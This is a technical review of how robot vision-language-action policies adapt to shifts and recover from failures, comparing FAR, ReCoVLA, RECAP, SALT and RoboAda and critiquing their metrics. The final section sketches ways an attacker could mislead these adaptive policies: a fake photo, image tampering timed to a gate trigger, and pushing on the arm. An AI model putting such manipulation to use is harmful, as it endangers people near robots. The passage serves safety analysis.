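*FAR* (Failure-Aware Retry), by Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), updates the policy between a failed attempt and the next one. The researchers tested it on small diffusion policies rather than VLA models, and trained each policy from scratch on 3 to 100 demonstrations of a single task. Like a flow-matching model, a diffusion policy turns random noise into an action chunk, which in these tests contained eight actions.

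FAR relies on the simulator, or a person watching the physical robot, to detect failures. An attempt fails if the task is incomplete when time runs out. The arm then returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where the failed attempt left them.

To find the mistake, FAR uses a critic that the team trained on the demonstrations. For each chunk in the failed attempt, it calculates how much the critic's estimate V changed:

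ΔV_t = V(s_{t+8}) − V(s_t)

If the gripper pushes a can away, V drops. FAR treats the 10% of chunks with the lowest ΔV as mistakes. For each one, the policy generates 64 alternatives from the same situation. FAR discards those that are too similar to the mistake or extremely different from it, and keeps the eight that the critic rates highest. It then trains the policy to prefer each alternative a⁺ to the mistake a⁻ by minimizing

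L = −log σ(β[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)])

Here ℓ is the policy's error when it tries to remove noise from a chunk, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Diffusion policies don't readily provide the probability of a chunk, so FAR uses ℓ instead. A low error roughly means that the policy is likely to produce that chunk.

The update takes ten training steps, or 1.5 to 3 seconds. During the retry, FAR also adds small random movements to about half of the actions, so the robot tries things its demonstrations didn't contain.

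### How much the extra attempts contribute

Hao and colleagues ran 50 trials per task with each of three random seeds. The table shows average success rates in per cent. Bellman-Guided Retrials is an earlier method that does not change the weights and, near a past mistake, picks the candidate action furthest from the one that failed.

| Method | Six ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | Three RoboMimic tasks |
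|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0 | 52.2 |
| Up to five attempts, same policy | 59.1 | 64.9 |
| Up to five, Bellman-Guided Retrials | 57.8 | 65.1 |
| Up to five, FAR | 63.4 | 70.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.6 percentage points is measured against a single attempt. About 12 of those points come from letting the unchanged policy try again, and FAR adds the other five. FAR beat plain retrying in all twelve combinations of task and number of demonstrations, so its advantage is probably real, but the size varies. FAR leads by 18 points on lifting a block after five demonstrations, and by an average of four points across the other eleven combinations.

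Plain retrying helps much less than independent attempts would. In a task where the robot must poke a cube to a target with a tool, one attempt succeeds 36.0% of the time. Five independent attempts would raise this to 89%, but plain retrying raised it only to 37.3%. The policy seems to repeat its mistakes, or the first failure leaves the cube somewhere the policy can't handle. FAR reached only 39.3% on the same task.

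Random movement accounts for a good part of FAR's advantage. In six of the twelve combinations, plain retrying succeeded 68.3% of the time. Adding only the random movements raised this to 72.0%, only the policy update to 72.8%, and both to 74.9%. The update also depends on having good alternatives. When Hao and colleagues trained the policy only to avoid its mistakes, success fell to 61.3%, below plain retrying.

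Reacting sooner didn't help either. When a variant of FAR checked for falls in V during the attempt instead of at the end, success dropped to 56.2%. The robot kept returning to earlier positions and made no further progress. A fall in estimated progress is therefore a poor reason to abandon an attempt, and the same concern applies to TT-VLA's step-by-step rewards.

A physical xArm robot tried to close a drawer, put a lid on a pot and pour tea, with 20 trials per task and up to three attempts per trial. FAR raised average success by 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt, or seven more successes in 60 trials. This gain again includes the benefit of the extra attempts.

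None of these tests introduces a distribution shift. The failures come from policies trained on few demonstrations, so FAR's results are evidence about completing a task after a failed attempt, not about restoring performance after a camera moves or a motor weakens. FAR might help in those cases too, but its critic, like VLAC, would have to evaluate unfamiliar images.

### Does the first attempt improve?

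Hao and colleagues used a separate training loop in simulation to test whether rescues could make the robot less likely to fail next time. In each round, the robot works through 20 starting scenes, with up to three or five attempts at each. The critic then learns from all the recordings, including failures. The policy learns from the demonstrations and the successful attempts, including retries, and gives more weight to actions that the critic rates above average.

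Success rose over the rounds, and it rose faster with FAR than with the standard policy. This was true at equal numbers of scene resets and at equal numbers of simulated steps. The comparison by steps is fairer because retries give the robot more practice per scene.

Hao and colleagues don't state whether their evaluations of the improved policy count only first attempts. If retries count, some of the improvement could come from better second or third attempts. The results show that training on rescues is useful, but not that the robot fails less often on its first try.

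### How ReCoVLA turns a diagnosis into a reward

In *ReCoVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA model, on 40 demonstrations per task and then froze it. Their method uses simulation to train corrections for particular kinds of failure, then selects among these corrections on the physical robot.

First, the frozen policy attempts the tasks in simulation, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, examines the failures. For each one, it names the type of failure, the stage of recovery and the objects involved, and gives its confidence. It also selects the relevant rewards from a short list that covers reaching, grasping, placing and closing. A fixed program turns these choices into a reward for each step:

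R = Σ_k m_k · g_k · [φ_k(after) − φ_k(before)] − Ω

The mask m_k is 1 for the rewards that the vision-language model selected and 0 for the rest. φ_k measures progress, and Ω penalizes large or jerky corrections. The gate g_k switches a reward on only when the robot is ready for that stage.

Suppose a piece of broccoli is in the wrong bowl, 40 cm from the right dish. Progress in placing it is 1 − d/40, where d is the remaining distance in centimetres, so moving it 10 cm closer earns a reward of 0.25. The gate withholds this reward until the gripper holds the broccoli, because the robot could otherwise earn it by pushing the bowl along the table.

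PPO then trains a small network for each type of failure. Each network outputs a correction that the robot adds to the frozen policy's action. The simulator provides every object's position, so training doesn't depend on progress estimated from images.

On the physical robot, the vision-language model receives five recent images, taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognizes a known failure with enough confidence, it activates the matching network. Otherwise the frozen policy continues alone. No weights change during deployment, so ReCoVLA prepares for failures in advance rather than adapting online. To handle a new type of failure, the team must reproduce it in simulation and train another network.

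### The test with substituted objects

Hu and colleagues tested ReCoVLA on a physical Fetch robot, first with familiar objects and then with one object in each task replaced. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 20 trials per task and method.

| Task | Replacement | Frozen, familiar | ReCoVLA, familiar | Frozen, replaced | ReCoVLA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting vegetables | Tomato for pumpkin | 25 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
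| Throwing away cans | Taller can | 45 | 75 | 30 | 70 |
| Packing a toolbox | Tape for cable | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | | 26.7 | 61.7 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

With replaced objects, the frozen policy succeeded in 6 of 60 trials and ReCoVLA in 32. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but most of it has little to do with the replacements, because ReCoVLA already gained 35.0 points over the frozen policy with familiar objects, compared with 43.3 after the change. The extra 8.3 points are five trials in 60, which could easily be chance. ReCoVLA regained 260% of the lost success, but as with PPO earlier, this figure mainly reflects weaknesses that the policy had before the shift.

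The frozen policy and ReCoVLA used the same base model, robot and tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the recovery system as a whole. That system includes a second large model and a set of correction networks, each trained for 300,000 steps in simulation. The test with replaced objects can't separate the second model's contribution from that of the correction networks.

The tests with familiar objects give more information about what each part of the system contributes. The gates seem to matter a great deal, since a version with the same vision-language model but no gates averaged 40.0% on the physical robot, 21.7 points below the full system. A version that rewarded every part of the task at once averaged 26.7%, the same as the frozen policy. Hu and colleagues did not test either version with the replaced objects.

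ReCoVLA may also have benefited from the time limits. Both methods had the same limit for each task, twice the average length of a human demonstration, but a trial also ended after three minutes without progress. A robot that gets moving again avoids that cut-off, so ReCoVLA could use more of the time allowed. The paper also has no baseline in which the arm returns to its starting pose and tries again, a procedure that produced most of FAR's gain.

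The vision-language model correctly identified the type of failure in 84.6% of 117 cases on the physical robot and in 79.5% of the toolbox cases. These figures cover only known types of failure, so they don't measure how often the model raises a false alarm.

### Robots that learn from their own work

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model from Physical Intelligence on its own attempts to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, also uses corrections from a person, who takes over the robot by remote control when it makes a mistake.

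After a batch of attempts, people label each one as a success or a failure. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. If it predicts 400 remaining steps and then, 50 steps later, predicts 330, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. RECAP labels actions "positive" if they put the robot far enough ahead and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always "positive". The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. At deployment it receives the "positive" label, which steers it towards the better actions. This method works with flow matching because RECAP never has to calculate an action's probability.

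The amount of human correction depended on the task. People made no corrections when the robot folded T-shirts and shorts. Its success rate passed 90% after one round of 300 attempts, and after two rounds it folded 50% more items per hour. For boxes, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 in which a person intervened (37.5% of the total). With a ten-minute limit per attempt, a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time. For both tasks, people also judged the outcomes and reset the scenes.

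Other teams are working on the same problems. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a GR00T model for humanoid robots in shops, and still uses human corrections. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) reports 73.1% fewer failures that require human intervention during training on physical robots. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a faster reinforcement learning method that improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

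π∗0.6 provides little evidence about changed conditions. The closest thing to a controlled test started every attempt with a T-shirt laid out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. But it had practised from that same layout, so this shows that RECAP can remove a known weakness, not that it can handle a new one.

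The long demonstrations are even harder to interpret. Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of making espresso, while Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's web post about the model, gives 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours. RECAP retrains the model between batches, so these runs demonstrate endurance, not learning during the run. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which did change its conditions. Neither account compares its performance there with the earlier policy's, so readers can't tell how much the move reduced success or how much of that loss RECAP's training prevented.

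## How the studies measure recovery, and what each measure hides

Success rates are hard to compare across adaptation studies because researchers chose different shifts and gave their robots different feedback and amounts of practice. The table lists seven methods, and its "nominal check" column shows what the researchers tested under ordinary conditions.

| Method | What shifts | When it begins | Feedback | Experience allowed | Measure | Nominal check | Physical test |
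|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD-VLA | Textures, objects, starting pose | At the start; in one test, at step 5 | True task reward | About 10,600 attempts, possibly all in normal scenes | Success, degradation margin | Same task in normal scenes | None |
| TT-VLA | Appearance, objects, wording, positions | Mostly at the start | Estimated progress | The current attempt | Success | None | 9 tests of 10 attempts |
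| Juno-TTT | Image noise, changing light | At the start | Recordings, success labels | 40 attempts | Success | Separate adaptation without a shift | 20 attempts per condition |
| SALT | Blur, fog | Partway | Unused part of the old plan | The current attempt | Success; partial credit on the physical arm | Clean images | 240 disturbed trials |
| RoboAda | Motors, loads, delay | Mostly at the start | Measured arm movement | The current attempt | Success | No shift, with a 5-point limit on harm | None |
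| FAR | Nothing; the robot has failed | After a failure | Failure detection, learned critic | Up to four failed attempts | Success within five attempts | All tests are nominal | 60 trials |
| ReCoVLA | One object per task | At the start | Diagnosis by a vision-language model | None; training takes place beforehand | Success | Familiar objects | 60 trials per condition |

ROAD-VLA raised success under shift by about 44 points and SALT by 9, but these gains don't show which method adapts better, because the tests differed. ROAD-VLA had thousands of attempts and a correct score for each, while SALT had only the rest of the current attempt to adapt. Each would probably fail the other's test, because ROAD-VLA can't learn much from a single attempt, and SALT resets after each one, so more practice wouldn't help it.

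### A smaller drop can belong to a worse policy

The degradation margin is a policy's normal success rate minus its success rate under shift. ROAD-VLA succeeded in 90% of attempts under normal conditions and 70% when Wang and colleagues covered the whole camera image with a flickering texture. PPO succeeded in 85% and 66%. ROAD-VLA did better in both conditions, but its margin was slightly worse, at 20 points to PPO's 19. The margin grows whenever an improvement in normal conditions doesn't fully carry over to the shifted ones.

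A method can also show a smaller drop partly because it does worse in normal conditions. In the test where the object jumps to a new place, ROAD-VLA's success rate fell by 11 points and PPO's by 16. Four points of that five-point difference come from ROAD-VLA's higher success under the shift, and the other point comes from its slightly lower success in normal conditions.

RoboAda's comparison with rival methods contains a much more extreme case. The table shows π0.5's success rates, in per cent, under five joint-level shifts. The TTT layer is one of the methods Zhang and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison.

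| Method | No shift | Shifted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.2 | 45.7 | 53.5 |
| TTT layer | 47.5 | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| RoboAda | 96.7 | 75.7 | 21.0 |

The TTT layer recovered none of the lost success and halved the policy's normal success, yet it would rank as by far the most robust of the three by margin alone. The margin is useful for describing how much a frozen policy loses, but readers need both success rates to compare adapted policies.

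### A share of what?

The share of lost success regained makes it possible to compare recovery from losses of different sizes. SALT regained 34% of the loss on SmolVLA (9.3 of 27.6 points) and 32% on GR00T N1.7 (7.3 of 22.8 points). These shares are nearly the same, though SALT seems to have helped SmolVLA more if recovery is measured only in points gained.

Those two averages hide how much recovery varied by type of image corruption. On SmolVLA, SALT regained 65% of the success lost to motion blur but only 13% of that lost to glass blur. On GR00T, the share ranged from 14% for fog to 40% for motion blur.

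The share also becomes unreliable when the loss is small. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, fog reduced the frozen GR00T's successes by only seven in 200 attempts. Self-training recovered five of these and SALT one, which gives shares of 71% and 14%. Across all five disturbances, however, self-training did worse than the frozen policy.

Measured recovery also depends on what counts as full recovery. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, RoboAda closed 91% of the gap to a correction that uses the true gain, offset and delay. It closed about 74% of the gap to the roughly 95% that the same policy achieves without a shift. The 91% figure is right for judging how well RoboAda estimates the disturbance, while the 74% figure is more useful to someone who wants the robot to work as before.

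The share of the gap that a method closes doesn't determine its success rate. On the systematic action disturbances in Guo and colleagues' tests, RoboAda closed only 74% of the gap to the perfectly informed correction but reached 91.0% success.

### Timing a recovery

None of these measures shows how long a robot takes to recover. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) define a recovery time for simulated assembly tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector, in *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*. In about half of the attempts that reach the stage where the parts touch, they move the gripper by 5 mm or 5 degrees, push it briefly during insertion, or place the object 3 mm from its usual position. Recovery time runs from this disturbance until the policy's predicted action first comes within 1.5 standard deviations of the undisturbed trajectory at the same stage of the task.

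The policies in these tests don't update their weights, but the same timing measure could be applied to an adaptation method. Only the measure's definition is useful here, because the paper's main results are success rates and two of its figures carry the warning "Numbers are illustrative pending verification".

Some attempts never produce a recovery time. Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event they are waiting for, as when a patient moves away during a medical trial. Singh and colleagues censor an attempt in three cases:

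- The robot fails within 500 milliseconds of the disturbance.
- The program that identifies the stage of the task has low confidence for at least 200 milliseconds.
- The attempt runs out of time.

They then use Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of attempts that have not yet recovered at time t:

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i/n_i), over all recovery times t_i up to t

Here d_i is the number of attempts that recover at time t_i, and n_i is the number still under observation just before t_i. A censored attempt drops out of n_i without counting as a recovery. The formula is valid only if censored attempts would have recovered about as quickly as those that remain. That may be a reasonable assumption for patients who move away during a medical study, but a robot that has failed the task will not recover later.

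Suppose two policies each face 100 disturbances (the figures are invented). The careful policy recovers after two seconds in 90 cases and fails almost at once in 10. The reckless policy recovers after one second in 40 cases and fails almost at once in 60. Singh and colleagues also report the median over uncensored attempts, which would be two seconds for the careful policy and one second for the reckless one, so the reckless policy looks twice as fast. The survival curve makes it look even better. Its 60 failures have dropped out by the one-second mark, so n = 40 and d = 40, and S falls to zero as if every attempt had recovered.

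Counting each failure as an attempt that never recovers fixes this problem. The reckless policy then recovers in 40% of attempts within one second, and no more recover after that, while the careful policy recovers in 90% within two seconds.

Ignoring very fast failures has some justification when a policy replans every 0.8 seconds, because it may not yet have received an image of the disturbance. OpenVLA replans after every action, so it could have responded. If a failure breaks a connector, the connector's owner will want it counted whether or not the policy had time to respond.

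SALT's results have a milder form of the same problem. On GR00T, the gate that starts the updates fires an average of 0.74 replans after the onset. That average covers the 674 episodes in which the gate fired at or after the onset and excludes the 246 in which it never fired.

Measuring recovery time by the predicted action causes its own problems. With a weak motor, a frozen policy may keep predicting ordinary actions, so its recovery time would be close to zero even though the arm keeps falling short. RoboAda sends a 20 mm command where a healthy robot would need 10 mm. It might never count as recovered if judged by these commands, even if the arm followed its plan perfectly. Timing the position of the arm or the object would be better.

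The width of the band also affects the measured recovery time. Singh and colleagues don't specify whether all the numbers in an action must be within 1.5σ at once. If eight numbers vary independently and follow a normal distribution, each is inside the band 87% of the time, but all eight are inside at once only 32% of the time. An undisturbed robot would then be outside the band in about two frames out of three, and a disturbed one could soon re-enter it by chance. The researchers correct a similar error in another of their tests, where a 3σ limit on each of the 128 numbers in an action chunk rejected about 42% of the chunks recorded from human demonstrations. Requiring the action to stay inside a suitably chosen band for about half a second would make the recovery time less dependent on chance.

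### What a learning curve leaves out

A method that learns over many attempts needs to be measured over a longer period. Wang and colleagues plot success under shift throughout training, and ROAD-VLA is ahead of PPO for much of it. With the flickering image, they report that ROAD-VLA peaked at 70.8%, against 64.1% for PPO. Since PPO finished at 66%, the 64.1% is probably its rate when ROAD-VLA peaked rather than its own peak. Comparing the two methods at that point favours ROAD-VLA. When the object jumps, ROAD-VLA leads by eight points at one stage of training but by only four at the end.

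Peak success rates are also partly luck. With a changing texture on the objects, ROAD-VLA's grasp success rate peaked at 81.8% at step 149 and ended at 76.0%, while PPO's peaked at 81.2% at step 164 and ended at 74.0%. If each step is one round of 64 parallel attempts, the whole run has about 166 steps, so PPO's rate fell seven percentage points in the last two. A policy is unlikely to get that much worse in two updates, so most of the drop is probably noise.

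Plotting performance against simulated steps also hides differences in training time. Both methods use the same number of steps, but in the time PPO takes to finish, ROAD-VLA completes only about 62% of its steps, even without counting the time needed to train its frozen critic. A curve plotted against hours would show a smaller lead for ROAD-VLA, or none.

A success curve also makes failures during practice easy to overlook. One way to count them is regret, the total shortfall from a reference success rate p* over N attempts:

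Regret = Σ (p* − y_i)

where y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If ROAD-VLA's success rose steadily from 30% to 73% over 10,600 attempts, about 5,100 of them would fail. Measured against its final normal rate of 88%, the regret would be about 3,900 successes. In a simulator these failures cost only computing time, but a physical robot could break a lot of crockery.

The true number of failures during practice is probably higher, because Wang and colleagues made the robot's choices more random in training than in evaluation. They set the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to 1.0 for training and 0.6 for evaluation. They don't report regret, and neither do the SALT and RoboAda teams, though regret matters less for methods that adapt within one attempt.

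RoboAda explicitly estimates what has changed, which gives a different way to measure how fast it recovers. Zhang and colleagues compare the estimated motor gain with the true one after each chunk, and the two match after four to six chunks. They also compare where the arm ends up after each chunk with where Cosmos Policy predicted it would be. With the gain halved, the frozen robot covers half of the predicted movement, and RoboAda restores most of the missing movement within four chunks. This measure is more informative than the policy's predicted actions because it tracks what the arm actually did.

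A robot's plan can get closer to the one it would have made from a clean image without the robot completing many more tasks. Under Gaussian blur, one SALT update brought SmolVLA's plan about a third closer to its clean-image plan, but across the five disturbances, a single update raised success by only 1.6 points.

### The onset can decide the verdict

SALT gains 0.4 points when the images are corrupted from the first replan, and 16.5 points, or 43% of the lost success, when the corruption begins 10% of the way through a normal run. A researcher who tested only the first case would reasonably conclude that SALT doesn't work, and testing either case alone would miss how much the gain depends on when the corruption starts.

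Measured recovery also depends on how the disturbance develops. SALT regains 25% of the lost success when the corruption builds up gradually over the first eight replans, 34% when it starts suddenly partway through and stays, and 54% when it starts the same way but clears after eight replans. The model, tasks and types of corruption were the same in all three cases, but SALT ran without its gate in the gradual and temporary ones.

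A late onset can also make a frozen policy look robust, because the robot has already done much of the task by then. The frozen SmolVLA succeeds in 33.5% of attempts when the corruption starts at 10% and in 53.9% when it starts at 75%. A success rate under shift is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the onset.

Studies can define the onset of a disturbance by the clock or by what the robot is doing. Lee and colleagues use the clock, starting the disturbance at the same replan for every method. This is simple and fair, but a slower method may be at an earlier stage of the task by then. LIBERO-MAX, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use for some of their tests, applies one of eight changes once the gripper is within 18 cm of a chosen object. These include moving the target, inserting an obstacle and changing the lighting.

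Such a trigger makes the change happen at a relevant moment, but one method may reach it more often than another. When Zhang and colleagues added hidden physical shifts to LIBERO-MAX, a frozen policy with a badly slowed arm might never have got close enough to trigger the change, in which case the adapted policy faced a harder test. RoboAda still raised average success from 13.5% to 35.6%, but the results don't show how often each policy reached the trigger.

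### Seconds instead of steps

LIBERO limits attempts by steps instead of seconds, so delay doesn't lower a method's score. But the methods differ greatly in speed, according to timings that Lee and colleagues measured on an H200 processor. Suppose the robot waits for each new SmolVLA plan, then executes eight actions in 0.4 seconds. In one minute, the frozen policy would execute about 900 actions, and SALT would execute about 500 if it updated at every replan. BID, which generates 16 candidate plans and takes about 4.5 seconds to replan, would execute fewer than 100.

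With an onset at 10%, SALT makes about 44 updates over a whole attempt. The robot moves for about 18 seconds in that period, and the updates add almost 19 seconds of waiting. This delay may be acceptable for putting groceries in a basket, but not for catching a sliding cup.

A fairer test would set a time limit in seconds and keep the simulated world moving while the network computes. RoboAda would lose almost no performance, since it adds only about a millisecond per step on Cosmos Policy.

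### Harm that an average can miss

On clean images, SALT lowers SmolVLA's success rate from 71.5% to 70.5%, or two fewer successes in 200 attempts. The average would be the same whether SALT turned two successes into failures and fixed no failures, or turned 20 successes into failures and fixed 18. The second case would worry anyone who had been relying on one of those 20 tasks. Since the two policies started from the same scenes, Lee and colleagues could have reported how many attempts changed in each direction.

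A study that finds a small average loss may also have too few attempts to rule out a larger one. On Fast-WAM without a shift, RoboAda had a net loss of probably three successes in 80 attempts, which is within the 5-point limit that Zhang and colleagues set. But even if RoboAda turned only three successes into failures and no failures into successes, the data would still be compatible with a true loss of eight or nine points. To show that a method is harmless, researchers need enough attempts to rule out the losses they would consider harmful.

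A single setting can also determine whether adaptation does harm. When Lee and colleagues applied ActMAD to GR00T using the learning rate that had worked for SmolVLA, the policy failed every attempt on clean images. Success returned to normal when they reduced the rate a hundredfold. Someone would need to check the learning rate before a deployed robot started adapting.

Forgetting is a different kind of harm, in which learning one task makes the model worse at another. Wang and colleagues include preserving the model's general abilities in their definition of the problem. But all seven of their environments involve putting an object on a plate or another receptacle, so their nominal check can't detect whether a robot has forgotten how to open a drawer.

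Researchers could test for forgetting simply by measuring success on several other tasks before and after adaptation and reporting the average and worst drops. LIBERO would suit this well because it was built to study forgetting. SALT avoids lasting damage by resetting its changes after each attempt, and RoboAda doesn't alter the policy's weights. The drawback is that the robot has to adapt again the next time, even if the same fault is still there.

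### When the old conditions return

An adaptation method may help a robot work in a kitchen as it gets dark in the evening, then fail when the light returns in the morning because it has adjusted to the dark. It might also learn nothing from the first evening that helps on the second. Testing for both problems requires a sequence such as light, dark, light, dark, with a success rate for each stage and no reset between them.

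Lee and colleagues come closest to testing whether continued updates do harm after a corruption ends, because they corrupt the images only temporarily. SALT keeps updating after the images clear and still raises the success rate, so the continued updates do no obvious damage. But they measure success over the whole attempt, so the benefit during the corruption could hide some harm afterwards.

RoboAda's hidden load appears when the robot grasps an object and disappears when it lets go, so this happens twice in a task with two objects. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the arm behaves just after each release, when it could jump upwards because it is still correcting for the lost weight. They also test a second change partway through an attempt, in which the motor's gain drops to 0.3 after 80 steps and stays there.

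A motor that recovers would be a harder test. At a gain of 0.3, the right correction is to send commands about 3.3 times as large as planned, the most that RoboAda's formula allows. If the motor suddenly returned to full strength, the arm would move up to 3.3 times as far as intended until RoboAda adjusted, though the limit on individual commands would cap the arm's speed. RoboAda couldn't adjust before the next chunk, and its estimate might need several more chunks to settle. The team trained RoboAda's settings on synthetic robots that sometimes change partway through, so RoboAda may handle a recovery well, but the published tests don't show this.

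### How many attempts are enough?

Many of the physical tests are too small to detect a moderate improvement. Researchers need about 385 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. TT-VLA's physical tests had ten attempts each, and Juno-TTT's had 20.

Starting both policies from the same scenes makes it possible to detect smaller differences with the same number of attempts. Lee and colleagues count the episodes that only one of two methods solves and test whether the split could be due to chance. For example, they compared SALT's usual target with a plan made from a clean copy of the current image. In 114 episodes only the clean plan succeeded, and in 77 only the usual target did, which gives p = 0.009. Treating the two sets of 1,000 attempts as unrelated would have given a p-value of about 0.1 for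 the same difference of 3.7 percentage points.

Pairing also explains why two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is clear. With an onset at 75%, the 95% interval is 48.2–59.5% for the frozen policy and 56.6–68.5% for SALT, but the interval for the gain is 5.6–11.7 points, well above zero. The gain's interval is narrower because some scenes are hard for both policies, and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty.

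The intervals for the two success rates are almost twice as wide as they would be for 1,000 independent attempts, probably because the attempts use only 200 starting scenes, each under five disturbances. A scene that is hard under fog is probably also hard under blur. The binomial test doesn't account for this correlation, so its p-values may be somewhat too small.

Pairing doesn't remove the luck involved in training a policy. ROAD-VLA has to train a new policy for each random seed, and Wang and colleagues used three. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. ROAD-VLA's success rate with an unusual starting pose is 79%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the interval extends about 17 points either way. PPO's success rate under normal conditions in the same environment is 87% with a standard deviation of zero, but three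 runs can agree by chance, so a fourth might not reach 87%.

SALT and RoboAda start from already trained policies, so their tests don't need new training runs. But their results apply to those particular policies, and another copy of SmolVLA trained with a different seed might gain more or less.

Researchers can also make a method look better than it is by tuning it on the scenes they later use to test it. Zhang and colleagues guard against this better than most. On the two-armed robot, RoboAda raised success from 26.3% to 77.7% on scenes not used to choose its settings, doing almost as well as it did across all scenes. The team also repeated the main comparison on four more sets of starting scenes, where RoboAda reached 70–73% and the best competing method 52–57%.

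Partial credit gets more information from each attempt, because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never touches the object. Lee and colleagues use progress scores on the physical arm for this reason, and cite *Beyond Binary Success*, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, as an example.

A score that gives partial credit can rank policies differently from how a user would. In Lee and colleagues' task with two toy cats, the robot earns 0.5 for placing the first cat in its cup, 0.75 once it also touches the second, and 1 for placing both. Suppose one policy completes half of its trials and achieves nothing in the rest, while another always stops after touching the second cat. The first averages 0.5 and the second 0.75, although the second never completes the task. A progress score is good evidence that two policies differ, but studies should report the number of completed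 tasks beside it.

### Unsafe contact and manipulation

In LIBERO, an attempt succeeds if the objects end up in the right places, even if the arm hit the stove on the way. This omission matters more when a robot is adapting, because its movements may change before anyone has checked them. The reported results for ROAD-VLA, SALT and RoboAda include no counts of collisions or excessive forces. The closest measure among the studies discussed earlier is in *Failure-Aware RL*, which counts failures that require human intervention during training. Simulators already calculate contact forces, so they could easily record the largest force and the number of collisions.

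Someone could also deliberately feed the robot misleading evidence, and the three teams report no tests of this. Holding a photograph of the finished task in front of the camera might cause TT-VLA's progress estimator to reward whatever the robot is doing. With SALT, an attacker could subtly alter the image, wait for the robot to make a bad plan, and then flash a light to open the gate. SALT would then train the policy towards the bad plan and keep the change until the attempt ended.

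RoboAda doesn't depend on images, but a person could still mislead it by leaning steadily against the arm until RoboAda inferred a weak motor or a load, then stepping away. The arm would overshoot, as it might after a motor recovered. This could also happen by accident, so it would be worth testing even where nobody expects an attack.

The limits built into these methods would contain some of the damage. SALT can't change any of the strengths it adjusts by more than about 16%, and RoboAda keeps its commands within the policy's normal range. But neither limit was designed to protect against people, and a robot can hurt someone without exceeding its normal range of commands.
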